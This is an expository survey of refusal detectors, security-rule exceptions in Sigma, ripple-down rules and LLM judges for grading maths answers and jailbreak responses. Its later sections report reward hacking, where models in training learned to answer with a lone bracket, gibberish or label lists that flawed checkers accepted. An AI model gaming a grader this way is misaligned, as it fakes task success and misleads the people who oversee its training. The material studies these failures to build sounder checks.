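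Chance may also have contributed. The Wilson intervals run from 19% to 44% for AdvBench and from 7% to 26% for HarmBench, so they overlap. Testing the rules on AdvBench prompts outside the original sample would help separate the explanations. If the rate stayed near 30%, the difference would mostly be due to HarmBench's subjects. If it fell towards 14%, the rules would probably have been fitted too closely to the first 50 prompts.

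The rewrite also caused false alarms. In an early test, it flagged "Explain how phishing works so I can train my employees". Maiorano chose harmless prompts that were easy to confuse with attacks, so the 7.7% false alarm rate is not an estimate for everyday use. Even for prompts of this kind, the interval runs from 2% to 24%, because there were only 26 of them.

The drop from 30 to 15 came instead from differences in the live system's search software. It did not support the `\b` marker for word edges, so Maiorano removed it from the rules, and it was case-sensitive, unlike the test script. A separate group of rules for attacks on websites stopped matching anything. They therefore flagged none of 50 harmless web requests, which would have looked perfect to anyone testing only for false alarms.

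### A protocol for repairs

The following procedure keeps these costs visible.

1. Name the cause of the failure, decide how many false alarms a miss is worth, and decide when to stop.
2. Fix the cause, not just the string that failed.
3. Rerun all old cases through the whole program and list the regressions.
4. Compare the old and new versions on a large amount of unlabelled text.
5. Test the new version on fresh probes.
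6. Estimate its error rates on a fresh natural sample.

To catch "I'm unable to open attachments", the author could add "unable to" to the rule, but that would also flag "If you are unable to sleep, try reading." The rule is meant to catch a chatbot describing its own inability, so a better pattern is `\b(i'm|i am) (unable|not able) to\b`. It matches several wordings of the refusal but not the advice about sleep.

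The scope of an exception matters as much as its wording. Suppose the author wants to stop flagging "Sorry to hear about your cold." An exception that cancels the flag for any reply containing "sorry to hear" would also stop the detector from flagging "Sorry to hear about your cold, but I can't prescribe anything." The pattern `sorry(?! to hear)` matches "sorry" only when "to hear" does not come next, so the detector skips the opening phrase but still finds "I can't" later in the reply. Facebook used the same construction to match "corona" but not "corona beer".

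Each exception needs at least two permanent tests, one to check that the false alarm stays fixed and another to check that the exception doesn't let through too much. The old cases should also include the development examples and every earlier probe. The detector's original eight replies are not enough, because the rule about the first 20 characters classifies them all correctly. Testing the reply "Your draft reads well. I can't send it for you, though" would have revealed the loss. The CRS project's *Testing the Rule Set* describes a test program that sends requests to a web server running the rules, which can catch faults that testing the regex alone would miss.

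Old cases can't show how often an edit affects real inputs. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that Reddit moderators who used automated rules had trouble predicting what a rule would do before they used it. Running the old and new versions of the rule on stored text shows directly how often the results change. Facebook's developers read the 50 most frequent new and lost matches after each change. They also kept a short list of terms certain to be correct, such as "coronavirus", to confirm most matches automatically. In one check of 200 Bengali examples, this left only 7 for a person to read.

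Comparing the old and new versions of a rule on the same replies can reveal mistakes in the edit. An edit that only tightens the rule should produce no new matches, and one that only broadens it should lose none. The comparison also reduces the number of replies the tester has to label. The repair to the refusal detector changed its output on 47 of 1,000 replies, so a random sample of 200 would contain only about nine changed ones. Running both versions on 10,000 replies would produce about 470 changed ones, and the tester could label 100 of those to estimate what the repair gained and lost. The tester still needs a fresh natural sample to estimate the errors that both versions make.

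Fresh probes should test for the error that the repair is likely to cause. If the repair tightened the rule, the probes should be true cases that the new condition might exclude, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the edit. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which language models write and revise rules for detecting attacks on websites. The system first tests each rule on seven synthetic attacks and three harmless requests, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly. Two errors are allowed because some synthetic labels may be wrong, but a rule can therefore pass even if it flags two of the three harmless requests. Garg and colleagues also note that they lack harmless requests that closely resemble attacks.

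A later check on real traffic passes a rule only if it matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses and more than 70% of those addresses have a record of malicious activity. This can reject rules that are far too broad or that match almost nothing, but it can't measure how many attacks a rule misses. Security engineers review the rules that pass.

The system also gives the language model the reasons a rule failed, such as a pattern that is too loose. In a trial on 50 software vulnerabilities, adding a language-model check and its reasons produced as many good rules as before and 67% fewer rules that caused false positives. The trial added the check and the reasons together, so it doesn't show how much the reasons helped.

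Without a stopping rule, an author can keep patching until the test set contains no errors, and by then the score means little. Amazon's system allows each candidate rule at most five attempts at refinement, and Liu and colleagues also set a limit in advance. A person could stop on reaching a target precision and recall on a fresh sample, or fix only patterns that cause at least a set number of errors. The number of available labels also limits the rounds of edits, because each round needs a new sample, so 1,000 labels at 200 per sample allow five rounds.

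Some errors should remain on the list of known faults. Further edits to the detector's phrases can't fix the error on "Sorry, no", for example, because the correct label depends on the user's request.

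## How exceptions accumulate in maintained rule sets

A rule's author can test one new exception in a few minutes, but a rule that stays in use for years may collect dozens. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces the history of one such rule in Sigma, the community project for security rules. The rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows library for handling backup copies. Ransomware does this just before encrypting a victim's files, but backup software also does it every day. Between July 2021 and April 2026, the maintainers added 27 exceptions to the rule. They later respelled three and removed none.

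Some of these exceptions cover whole folders of installed programs. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace the exception for the "Program Files" folder with exceptions for the specific applications they run. The maintainers had left the folder exception unchanged for three and a half years, and everyone who downloads the rule gets it.

### Why exceptions are easy to add and hard to remove

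The maintainer of a rule that often flags harmless activity has few good alternatives to adding an exception. Maintainers usually lack the authority to stop the activity. Making the rule more precise is slow, and it is impossible if the log entry contains nothing that distinguishes the activity from an attack. Lowering the alert's severity does not reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule loses all its detections.

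An exception removes a false alarm and keeps the rest of the rule. For example, one Sigma rule detects when important scheduled tasks are deleted. Upgrades of Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, delete and re-create such tasks, so every upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exception for accounts that belong to machines rather than people, and gave the reason in a comment.

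Removing an exception takes more work than adding one. Someone has to find out why it is there, whether the reason still applies and whether anything now depends on it. They also need a reason to look. People usually review a rule because of the alerts it raises, and an exception stops alerts that might have prompted a review.

An exception can also make the refusal detector miss refusals. Suppose its author adds a rule that "sorry" doesn't count as a sign of refusal when "to hear" follows it. If the chatbot later starts writing "Sorry to hear that, but this isn't something I discuss", the detector will label those refusals as answers, and someone who reads only the flagged replies won't see them.

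Security teams also notice false alarms far more than missed attacks. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people who write or revise rules for monitoring networks. Sixteen mentioned false positives as a sign of a rule's quality, but only three mentioned false negatives as a main concern. The teams seldom learned of missed attacks, so they rarely changed the rules in response.

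### Nine years of Sigma revisions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 revisions that changed the matching logic of 2,355 Sigma rules. They classified 1,642 revisions as narrowing a rule by adding exceptions and 304 as removing exceptions, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Among the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began, 37 wider and 41 the same.

The average number of exceptions added per rule, minus those withdrawn, rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection does not explain the accumulation. A few mass edits don't explain it either, since leaving out the 20 busiest days still gives a ratio of 4.9 to 1. Maintainers also add exceptions to established rules. The median rule was 492 days old when it gained one.

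Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated how long exceptions last using survival analysis, which can account for exceptions that have not yet ended. If an exception is two years old and still in force when the data ends, the method counts it as having lasted at least two years instead of discarding it or treating it as removed.

| Time since the exception was added | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
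| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

The analysis leaves out 58 of the 1,642 narrowing revisions because they had no measurable duration. Even if maintainers had reversed all 58 immediately, the three-year figure would still be about 84%.

Of the removals, 52% came within six months and 76% within a year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people notice a bad exception soon after adding it or not at all. That fits the idea that exceptions hide the evidence against them, but the data does not prove it, because the pattern would look the same if maintainers quickly removed the bad exceptions and the rest were valid. The exception for Defender's upgrades, for instance, should last as long as those upgrades keep deleting tasks.

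An exception matters more if no other rule covers the same behaviour. Sigma rules carry tags from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could check whether maintainers revisited such exceptions sooner. Maintainers had removed 8 of the 71 exceptions (11%) on rules that alone covered a technique, and 175 of the 1,268 (14%) on other tagged rules. The survival curves of the two groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.49).

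Dhananjeyan and Kumaran conclude that the consequences of an exception do not affect how long it lasts. Eight removals are too few to support such a firm conclusion. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 71 runs from 6% to 21%, so maintainers might remove these exceptions anywhere from less than half as often as the others to one and a half times as often. Rule authors also choose the tags themselves, and some tags are wrong.

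### Testing the detector of exceptions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's program for finding narrowing revisions is itself a rule-based classifier. The first version classified revisions by where in a rule's structure they added or removed conditions. When Dhananjeyan and Kumaran checked its results for rules that alone covered a technique, most of the revisions it had found were housekeeping, such as removing outdated field names.

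The final version compares three counts before and after each revision. E is the number of distinct conditions in the rule's exceptions, V is the number of values those conditions list, and S is the number of other conditions that restrict what the rule matches. A revision counts as narrowing if

ΔS ≤ 0, and either ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0

Counting values is necessary because a maintainer can create an exception by adding a program name to an existing list, which leaves the number of conditions unchanged. Of the 1,642 narrowing revisions, 503 (31%) were of this kind.

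Reading the program's output exposed two faults. One revision extended a rule to another type of log entry and added an exception to stop the new part from misfiring. The rule now caught more, but an early version of the program would have classified the change as narrowing, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran added the requirement that S must not increase. Another revision added an exception for the updater of Notepad++, a text editor, and a condition that any value would satisfy. The program counted that condition as wider coverage and did not detect the narrowing. It now ignores conditions that match everything.

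Dhananjeyan then judged 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' notes, and could not decide on 27. The program had flagged 58 of the decided revisions, and 48 of those were narrowing, a precision of 0.828 (95% interval 0.711 to 0.904). The estimated recall, weighted by the sizes of the unflagged groups, was 0.911.

Both figures may be somewhat optimistic. The only rater also helped write the program and discussed 15 of the revisions with an AI assistant. Some corrections to the program came after the labelling, and the Notepad++ revision is one of the 120, so part of the sample may have become development data.

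The recall estimate is also fragile. In the largest unflagged group, with 5,861 revisions, Dhananjeyan labeled only 13 and found no misses. One miss there would have counted as about 450 missed revisions and lowered the recall to about 0.70. Misses may well be rare in this group, because the program had found no change to the exceptions, but 13 labels are too few to establish that.

The main result is less sensitive to these problems. If only 82.8% of the 1,642 narrowing revisions were real and all 304 reversals were real, narrowing revisions would still outnumber reversals by 4.5 to 1.

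The program also makes the ratio too low in three cases. If a maintainer replaces several specific exceptions with one for a whole folder, the program records a reversal because the counts fall, although the rule now catches less. If a maintainer swaps one exception for another, the program records no net change. If a maintainer deletes a duplicate that differs only in capitalization, the program records a reversal, although Windows ignores capitalization.

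The maintainers' notes provide a separate check because the program never reads them. Terms such as "false positive" and "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the notes that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could match to a narrowing revision, compared with 15.6% of those for reversals and 3.0% of those for other revisions.

### Other measurements of the same problem

Long and Evans, whose prepared data Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reused, had found apparently much faster turnover, but only among changes that were later reversed. When a Sigma revision changed a rule's structure and the next revision restored it, the median time between the two was 114.5 hours. This happened in only 216 of the 2,355 rules. An exception from 2021 that is still in force has no effect on the median.

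The earlier study also shows that a rule can gain exceptions without catching less overall, because revisions can expand its coverage too. GPT-5 classified 41.3% of the Sigma revisions as expanding coverage and 30.2% as reducing false positives. Some revisions did both. In the history of the rule for renamed Windows programs, this was true of six of the seven revisions with a clear purpose.

Programmers also accumulate exceptions. Many use static analysers, which look for likely mistakes in code without running it, and silence warnings they consider unhelpful by adding comments to the code. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, found that the number of these comments generally grew over time in ten Python projects, and that programmers either removed a comment within months or left it for a long time.

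Of the 1,873 comments in the latest versions, 50.8% silenced no warnings. This can happen when a programmer fixes the code and forgets to remove the comment. A leftover comment can do harm by silencing warnings about code that someone writes later. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a comment came to silence more warnings than before, including six in which it had previously silenced none.

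### The case for exceptions

Without exceptions, many security teams could not keep up with their alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business explanation, which exceptions are meant to exclude.

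A few well-placed exceptions can save a lot of work. *Ruling the Rules*, a study of network monitoring, counted more than 62 million alerts, and analysts considered only 1.2% of them worth closer investigation. 0.5% of the rules produced over 80% of the alerts.

Too many alerts can also cause missed attacks. Staff at one company told Vermeer and colleagues about a supplier's new rule that flagged an old file-sharing protocol many businesses still used legitimately. The resulting flood of alerts "broke everything". A narrow exception would have been a small compromise to keep the monitoring system running.

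How much an exception weakens a rule depends on the exception's wording. An exception for one named file in a folder that only administrators can change barely weakens the rule, while an exception for a whole folder that any program can write to may weaken it a lot. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite research showing that attackers can exploit gaps in widely used rules of this kind.

### Reasons, expiry dates and reviews

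Recording the reason for an exception lets maintainers reconsider it later. Better documentation of rules, such as a history of changes, was the most common wish among the 17 people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed, though only 6 mentioned it. A useful record would include the input that caused the false alarm, so a later maintainer can remove the exception and see whether the false alarm returns.

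Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also propose giving each exception an expiry or review date, so that someone has to decide to keep it. A review date is probably safer than automatic expiry, which could bring back many false alarms at once when nobody is ready for them.

When reviewing an exception, the maintainer can run the rule with and without it on recent data to see which flags it removed. Suppose the exception for "sorry to hear" removed 400 flags last month. If the maintainer reads 100 of those replies and finds 15 refusals, the exception is hiding about 60 refusals a month and needs rewording. If the exception removed no flags, it may be safe to delete.

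Software can find exceptions that do nothing. In *RFR*, a message on a mailing list for Java developers, Joelsson (2025) quotes a proposal for a compiler warning about suppressions that don't suppress anything. Such exceptions are harder to identify in a public collection of security rules, because an exception that does nothing on one company's network may prevent hundreds of false alarms on another's. The companies that use the rules can check for them more easily.

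Maintainers of large collections need to decide which exceptions to review first. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran sorted 5,336 file names and paths in Sigma's exceptions by how broad they were and whether an attacker would need special privileges to exploit them. They would start with the 657 that were broad and required no privileges. Another 984 named a specific file and required privileges, so maintainers could leave those alone. A program can do this sorting from the text of the rules before anyone uses them, but it can't tell whether the excepted activity is harmless, since that depends on where the rule runs.

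### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules record each exception in the classifier itself. Paul Compton and R. Jansen developed the method in the late 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Adding a rule to such a system was easy, but *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* notes that new rules invariably affected the system's existing performance.

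According to a summary on the University of New South Wales page *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton and Jansen argued that experts cannot explain how they reach a conclusion and instead justify it in a particular context. It follows that experts should supply rules one at a time, in response to actual cases.

*Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* describes a system that starts with a single default label. When the system misclassifies a case, an expert adds a new rule as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong label, and the system stores the case with the new rule. The expert must choose a condition that separates the new case from the one stored with the rule being corrected.

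Here is a refusal detector with three such rules and the default label "answer".

| Rule | Corrects | Condition | Label | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the default | contains "sorry" | refusal | "Sorry, making phone calls is beyond what I am able to do." |
| 2 | rule 1 | contains "sorry to hear" | answer | "Sorry to hear about your cold. Honey and lemon may help." |
| 3 | rule 2 | contains "I can't" | refusal | "Sorry to hear about your cold, but I can't prescribe anything." |

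The detector checks rule 2 only if rule 1 applies, and rule 3 only if rule 2 applies. The last rule that applies determines the label. Rules 1 and 2 apply to the reply about honey and lemon, but rule 3 does not, so the detector labels it an answer. All three rules apply to the reply about prescribing, so the detector labels it a refusal.

Before the author added rule 3, rule 2 made the detector label the reply about prescribing as an answer. To correct this, the author needed something that appeared in that reply but not in the case stored with rule 2. "Sorry to hear" and "cold" appear in both, but "I can't" appears only in the new reply.

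Rule 3 can change the labels only of replies that reach rule 2. Anyone who later wonders why rule 2 exists can read its stored case, and can see that rule 3 depends on rule 2. Many of Sigma's exceptions have no such record.

The comparison with a stored case does not ensure that a new condition is good. "Prescribe" would also have separated the two replies, but it would miss most other refusals. Even "I can't" fails on "Sorry to hear about your exam. I can't imagine how that felt, but here is a study plan." The detector labels this reply a refusal, so the author would have to add a fourth rule under rule 3. One system in *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) has exceptions nested five levels deep.

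The structure can also lead to repetition. "I can't open that link" does not contain "sorry", so it never reaches rule 3 and gets the default label. The author would need a second rule for "I can't" elsewhere in the structure. To accept a curved apostrophe later, the author would have to edit both rules.

Medical laboratories have used ripple-down rules on a large scale. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2005) report that one laboratory, which used them to write comments on test results, added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted 6 million cases. That is about 18 rules a day, or one for every 375 cases. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* reports that experts could still write new rules very quickly in large, old systems. The evidence comes from the usage logs of a company that sells the method, and it concerns adding rules, not removing them. Ripple-down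 rules make each exception safer to add and easier to understand, but they don't stop exceptions from accumulating.

A system could also ask for a review when it meets an unfamiliar case. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes work towards expert systems that recognise when a case is beyond their competence and ask for help. The refusal detector, for example, might flag for human review any reply that rule 2 labels an answer but that looks very different from the advice about honey and lemon.

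## Replacing or supplementing rules with language-model judges

Someone who keeps finding errors in a set of rules has to decide whether to edit the rules again or have a language model assign the labels. That decision depends more on the kind of error than on the number of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one mathematical answer checker's failures on the kinds of answer it was meant to handle. Normalising the text would fix most of those failures, so it makes more sense to repair that checker than to replace it.

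Repairing rules achieves little when the same words appear in cases with different labels, as in Young's comparison of regexes with language-model judges, or when new wordings keep turning up. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted correct mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected into 31 categories. The most common cause of rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, though formatting and notation were also common causes. No list of patterns covers every way to word an answer. If recall on fresh samples stops rising even as the rule author adds patterns, it is probably time to try an LLM judge.

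### Four ways to grade an answer

Suppose a geometry problem asks for an angle, and the reference answer is π/4. A developer can grade responses with rules alone or with an LLM judge alone. A third design runs the rules first and sends the judge only the answers they reject. A fourth runs both and has a person decide when their results differ. Here is how each design might handle five answers if the judge sometimes rejects easy correct answers and accepts nonsense.

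| Answer | Correct? | Rules alone | Judge alone | Rules first, then judge | Person settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | yes | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 45° | yes | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| half a right angle | yes | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| { | no | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| π/3 | no | reject | reject | reject | reject |

Rules alone take almost no compute to run, but they reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms. A language-model judge alone needs a model call for every answer and can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Running the rules first avoids model calls for the answers they accept. Human review of answers on which the rules and the judge disagree corrects errors there, but it takes the most time and misses any error that both make.

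The errors of the rules-first design follow from those of its parts. Let f_R be the share of wrong answers that the rules accept and m_R the share of correct answers that they reject. Among the answers that reach the judge, let f_J be the share of wrong ones it accepts and m_J the share of correct ones it rejects. Then

false-positive rate = f_R + (1 − f_R)f_J

false-negative rate = m_R × m_J

Rules for mathematical answers accept hardly any wrong answers, so their false-positive rate, f_R, is close to zero. They pass nearly every wrong answer on to the judge, which makes the combined false-positive rate close to the judge's own rate, f_J. The rules therefore offer almost no protection against a judge that accepts wrong answers too easily.

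The design also can't correct the rules' false positives. If the refusal detector wrongly flags "Sorry to hear about your cold," a judge that receives only unflagged replies will never receive it. To correct that error, the developer would have to send the judge the flagged replies.

### Answer checkers on fixed test sets

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested rules and judges on language models' responses to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. In a check of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators. The table shows results for one collection of problems. The judge is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training in grading.

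| Design | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Judge alone | 97.9% | 77.4% |
| Rules first, then judge | 98.6% | 96.8% |

The judge alone did worse than the rules on both measures. Huang and colleagues suggest that small judges overthink some straightforward cases, which never reach the judge if the rules accept them first. The rules missed 6.5% of correct answers, and the judge recovered half of those. Rules miss more correct answers when the answers are less uniform, which leaves more for a judge to recover. On general science questions, three rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

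Adding a poor judge to the rules can give worse results than using the rules alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) graded one model's answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Grader | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 |
| LLM verifier | 81 | 168 |

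In one false negative, the rules rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the fraction 448/15625, which has the same value. The LLM verifier produced a false positive when it accepted a response that ended in a long row of empty answer boxes.

These counts limit how the other two designs could have performed. The rules rejected every wrong answer, so running them first would have kept all 168 of the verifier's false positives and recovered at most 52 correct answers. A person who settled the disagreements correctly would have left no false positives and at most 52 false negatives. Depending on how many correct answers both graders rejected, that person would have had to read between 197 and 301 of the 500 responses, which is not much less work than labelling the whole set by hand.

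### Training as an adversarial tester

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a checker than a fixed set of responses. In Huang and colleagues' version, a model writes eight responses to each problem, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all eight get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from that problem. Xu and colleagues found that, at one point early in training, a rule-based checker had rejected every response to 50% of the problems, while language-model annotators judged every response wrong for only 35%.

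Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies, from October 2026, gives a factor for how much of the training signal survives a checker's errors. With a false-positive rate f and a false-negative rate m, a correct response earns an average reward of 1 − m and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

1 − f − m

This is Youden's J again. When J is 1, the signal is intact. When it is 0, the model can't learn from the signal, and when it is below 0, training favours wrong answers.

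f and m can't be calculated from the MATH500 counts alone, because both depend on how many of the 500 answers were correct. The LLM verifier's factor is highest if about 205 were correct and 295 wrong, which gives 1 − 168/295 − 81/205, or about 0.035, compared with 0.75 for the rules. When Cai and colleagues trained four models, all four had lower average scores with rewards from an LLM judge alone than with rewards from rules, by 1 to 12 percentage points.

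The factor assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Training can tolerate many errors of that kind. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones, because training can make the pattern more common. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers, accepts 2% of ordinary wrong ones, and accepts any answer that consists of a single bracket. If one wrong answer in 1,000 is a bracket, the factor (the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is 0.88. But each accepted bracket makes brackets more likely in later rounds. The factor falls to 0.39 once brackets make up half of the wrong answers, and to about zero at 90%, a drop that a measurement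 taken before training would miss.

Training therefore acts as an adversarial test of the checker. It searches for whatever the checker rewards, and a wrong answer that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a correct one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward this way without getting better at the task.

Huang and colleagues saw this happen after they improved their judge. They fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict matched GPT-4o's, then applied it after the rules, as before. The middle column shows the judge's average precision and recall on responses that the rules rejected. The last column shows the trained model's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

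| Grader during training | Judge's precision and recall | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | no judge | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the original judge | 68%, 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned judge | 73%, 62% | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the fixed test set, but training with it produced a worse model. After about 450 rounds of training, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the model fell. The model had begun answering with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. On a second set of problems, training with this judge gave a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone.

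Higher accuracy on the test set did not prevent this because the test set contained ordinary attempts at the problems, so a judge could accept every lone bracket and lose almost no accuracy. Training also involved far more responses than the 8,000 in the test set. Each batch had 1,024 problems with eight responses each, so 450 batches would contain about 3.7 million responses.

The same search can exploit rules that check something easier than the real task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the output labeled those examples correctly. Models trained with that checker learned to list the labels instead, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a controlled experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy after training from 85.6% to 0.6%.

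### What a second opinion costs in training

Consulting the original judge after each rejection added 25.7% to Huang and colleagues' training time. Xu and colleagues' judge, TinyV, added only 6%. TinyV returns "True" or "False" immediately, whereas the original judge writes out its reasoning first. TinyV raised one model's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5. Xu and colleagues had chosen training questions on which the rules were known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

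Cai and colleagues had less success with a version that reduced computation by sending TinyV only a random tenth of the rejected responses. Three of their four models had lower average scores than with rules alone.

They got better results by also using those second opinions to estimate m, the share of correct responses that the rules reject, and adjusting the training for it. An accepted response gets a weight of m and a rejected one gets m − 1. If m is 0.2, the average weight of a correct response is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0, so false rejections no longer push the model away from correct answers on average. A wrong response that the rules always reject gets −0.8. This adjustment raised the scores of all four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over rules alone.

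Xu and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses, too many for human review to be practical. At 30 seconds each, a person would need almost 1,900 hours to read them. Two language models judged them instead, and both classified the same 38.5% as correct. In a hand check of 200 of those, only one was wrong.

### Responses to harmful requests

Safety researchers face the same choice of grader when they measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. A common lexical method counts a response as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. This inverts the refusal detector's output, so a refusal in unlisted wording becomes a false positive.

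*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight graders on 1,040 responses from two models. One author labelled every response by hand without seeing the graders' verdicts and found 48 harmful. The table shows five of the graders.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed | Responses wrongly added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 37 refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 85% |
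| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 9 | 8 | 83% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 69% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 22% | 27% |

Replacing the phrase list with GPT-4o would remove 19 false positives and add 2 misses, so it would be worthwhile unless a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false positive. The phrase list still did better than some learned graders. At least 32 of the moderation tool's 45 false positives were responses that the phrase list identified as refusals. The tool is given only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Evidently, a learned classifier can react to a topic and ignore its context, much as a keyword rule does.

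Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The labeller did not count an obviously joking piece of fake news as harmful, but the phrase list counts any response that isn't a refusal. The labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as ground truth. Still, the labels provide a standard that the Failure First re-grading lacked.

In the same data, all eight graders classified 918 responses as not harmful and 10 as harmful, and they split on the other 112. A person who read only those 112, or 11% of the total, would see 39 of the 48 harmful responses. The graders agreed on the other nine. Llama Guard 3 missed only three harmful responses altogether, so at most three of the nine can be among the 918. If the reviewer agreed with the original labeller, the whole procedure would therefore leave 0 to 3 misses and 1 to 4 false positives. It would require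 running all eight graders on every response, as well as the human reading.

### Why judges look accurate in one study and useless in another

An audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), found judges much less reliable. It compared four of them, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, with human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell to 45% for one combination of model and prompting method. However, the same classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 responses in Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

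Much of the difference comes from which responses the researchers labelled. They first ran another judge and kept only the responses it flagged as harmful. People then rated 1,437 of these 6,642 responses (22%) as harmful (the audit swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Selecting responses this way removed the plain refusals that any grader gets right and kept the harmless responses that the other judge had misclassified.

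Wan and colleagues' data shows how strong this effect can be. OpenAI's moderation tool judged 92% of all 1,040 responses correctly, but only 34% to 37% of the 122 that at least one grader had flagged. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to about 79% on the same subset. Both figures for each grader are correct, but the lower one covers only the cases that need judgement.

Selection is probably not the whole explanation. Mu's second dataset also leaves out refusals, yet the best judge on it agreed with 95.2% of the human labels. The audit used different models, and some of its responses came from methods that choose or optimise outputs using a judge's score. Like training, these methods tend to produce outputs that the judge scores wrongly. The audit's labellers also counted partial compliance as harmful even if the content would not work. A judge with a narrower definition would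 often not count such responses as harmful.

In the audit, the judges were also nearly unanimous but consistently wrong on some kinds of request. A reviewer who saw only the disagreements would miss those errors, so the reviewer should also read a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

The mathematical and safety results differ partly because a mathematical answer can be compared with a reference, and rules that do this seldom accept a wrong answer. Lists of refusal phrases have no reference for harm, so they produce many false positives. The consequences of errors also differ. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives harm training more than false negatives do at the same value of the factor, which favours strict rules. A researcher counting rare harmful responses also needs few false positives, but someone screening responses for human review may prefer Llama Guard 3,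 which missed the fewest harmful responses.

### Probing the judge

Judges need adversarial testing as much as rules do. After their training runs, Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of worthless answer, such as empty symbols and gibberish, for 471 problems. The table shows how often four judges accepted two of these kinds of answer. The two xVerify models return a verdict without writing out reasoning.

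| Judge | Empty symbols accepted | Misleading opening phrases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original small judge | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuned small judge | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These probes reveal a weakness that the accuracy figures did not show. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with the larger xVerify judge, they found no reward hacking. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. Size alone is not a reliable defence, since a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 37.8% of worthless answers of another kind.

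However, probe results don't predict exactly which faults a model will exploit during training. The original judge accepted almost a quarter of the empty symbols, yet the model in training did not exploit this fault. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to discover it. If so, a stronger model might. Fine-tuning reduced the judge's acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the model in training still used gibberish to exploit the judge.

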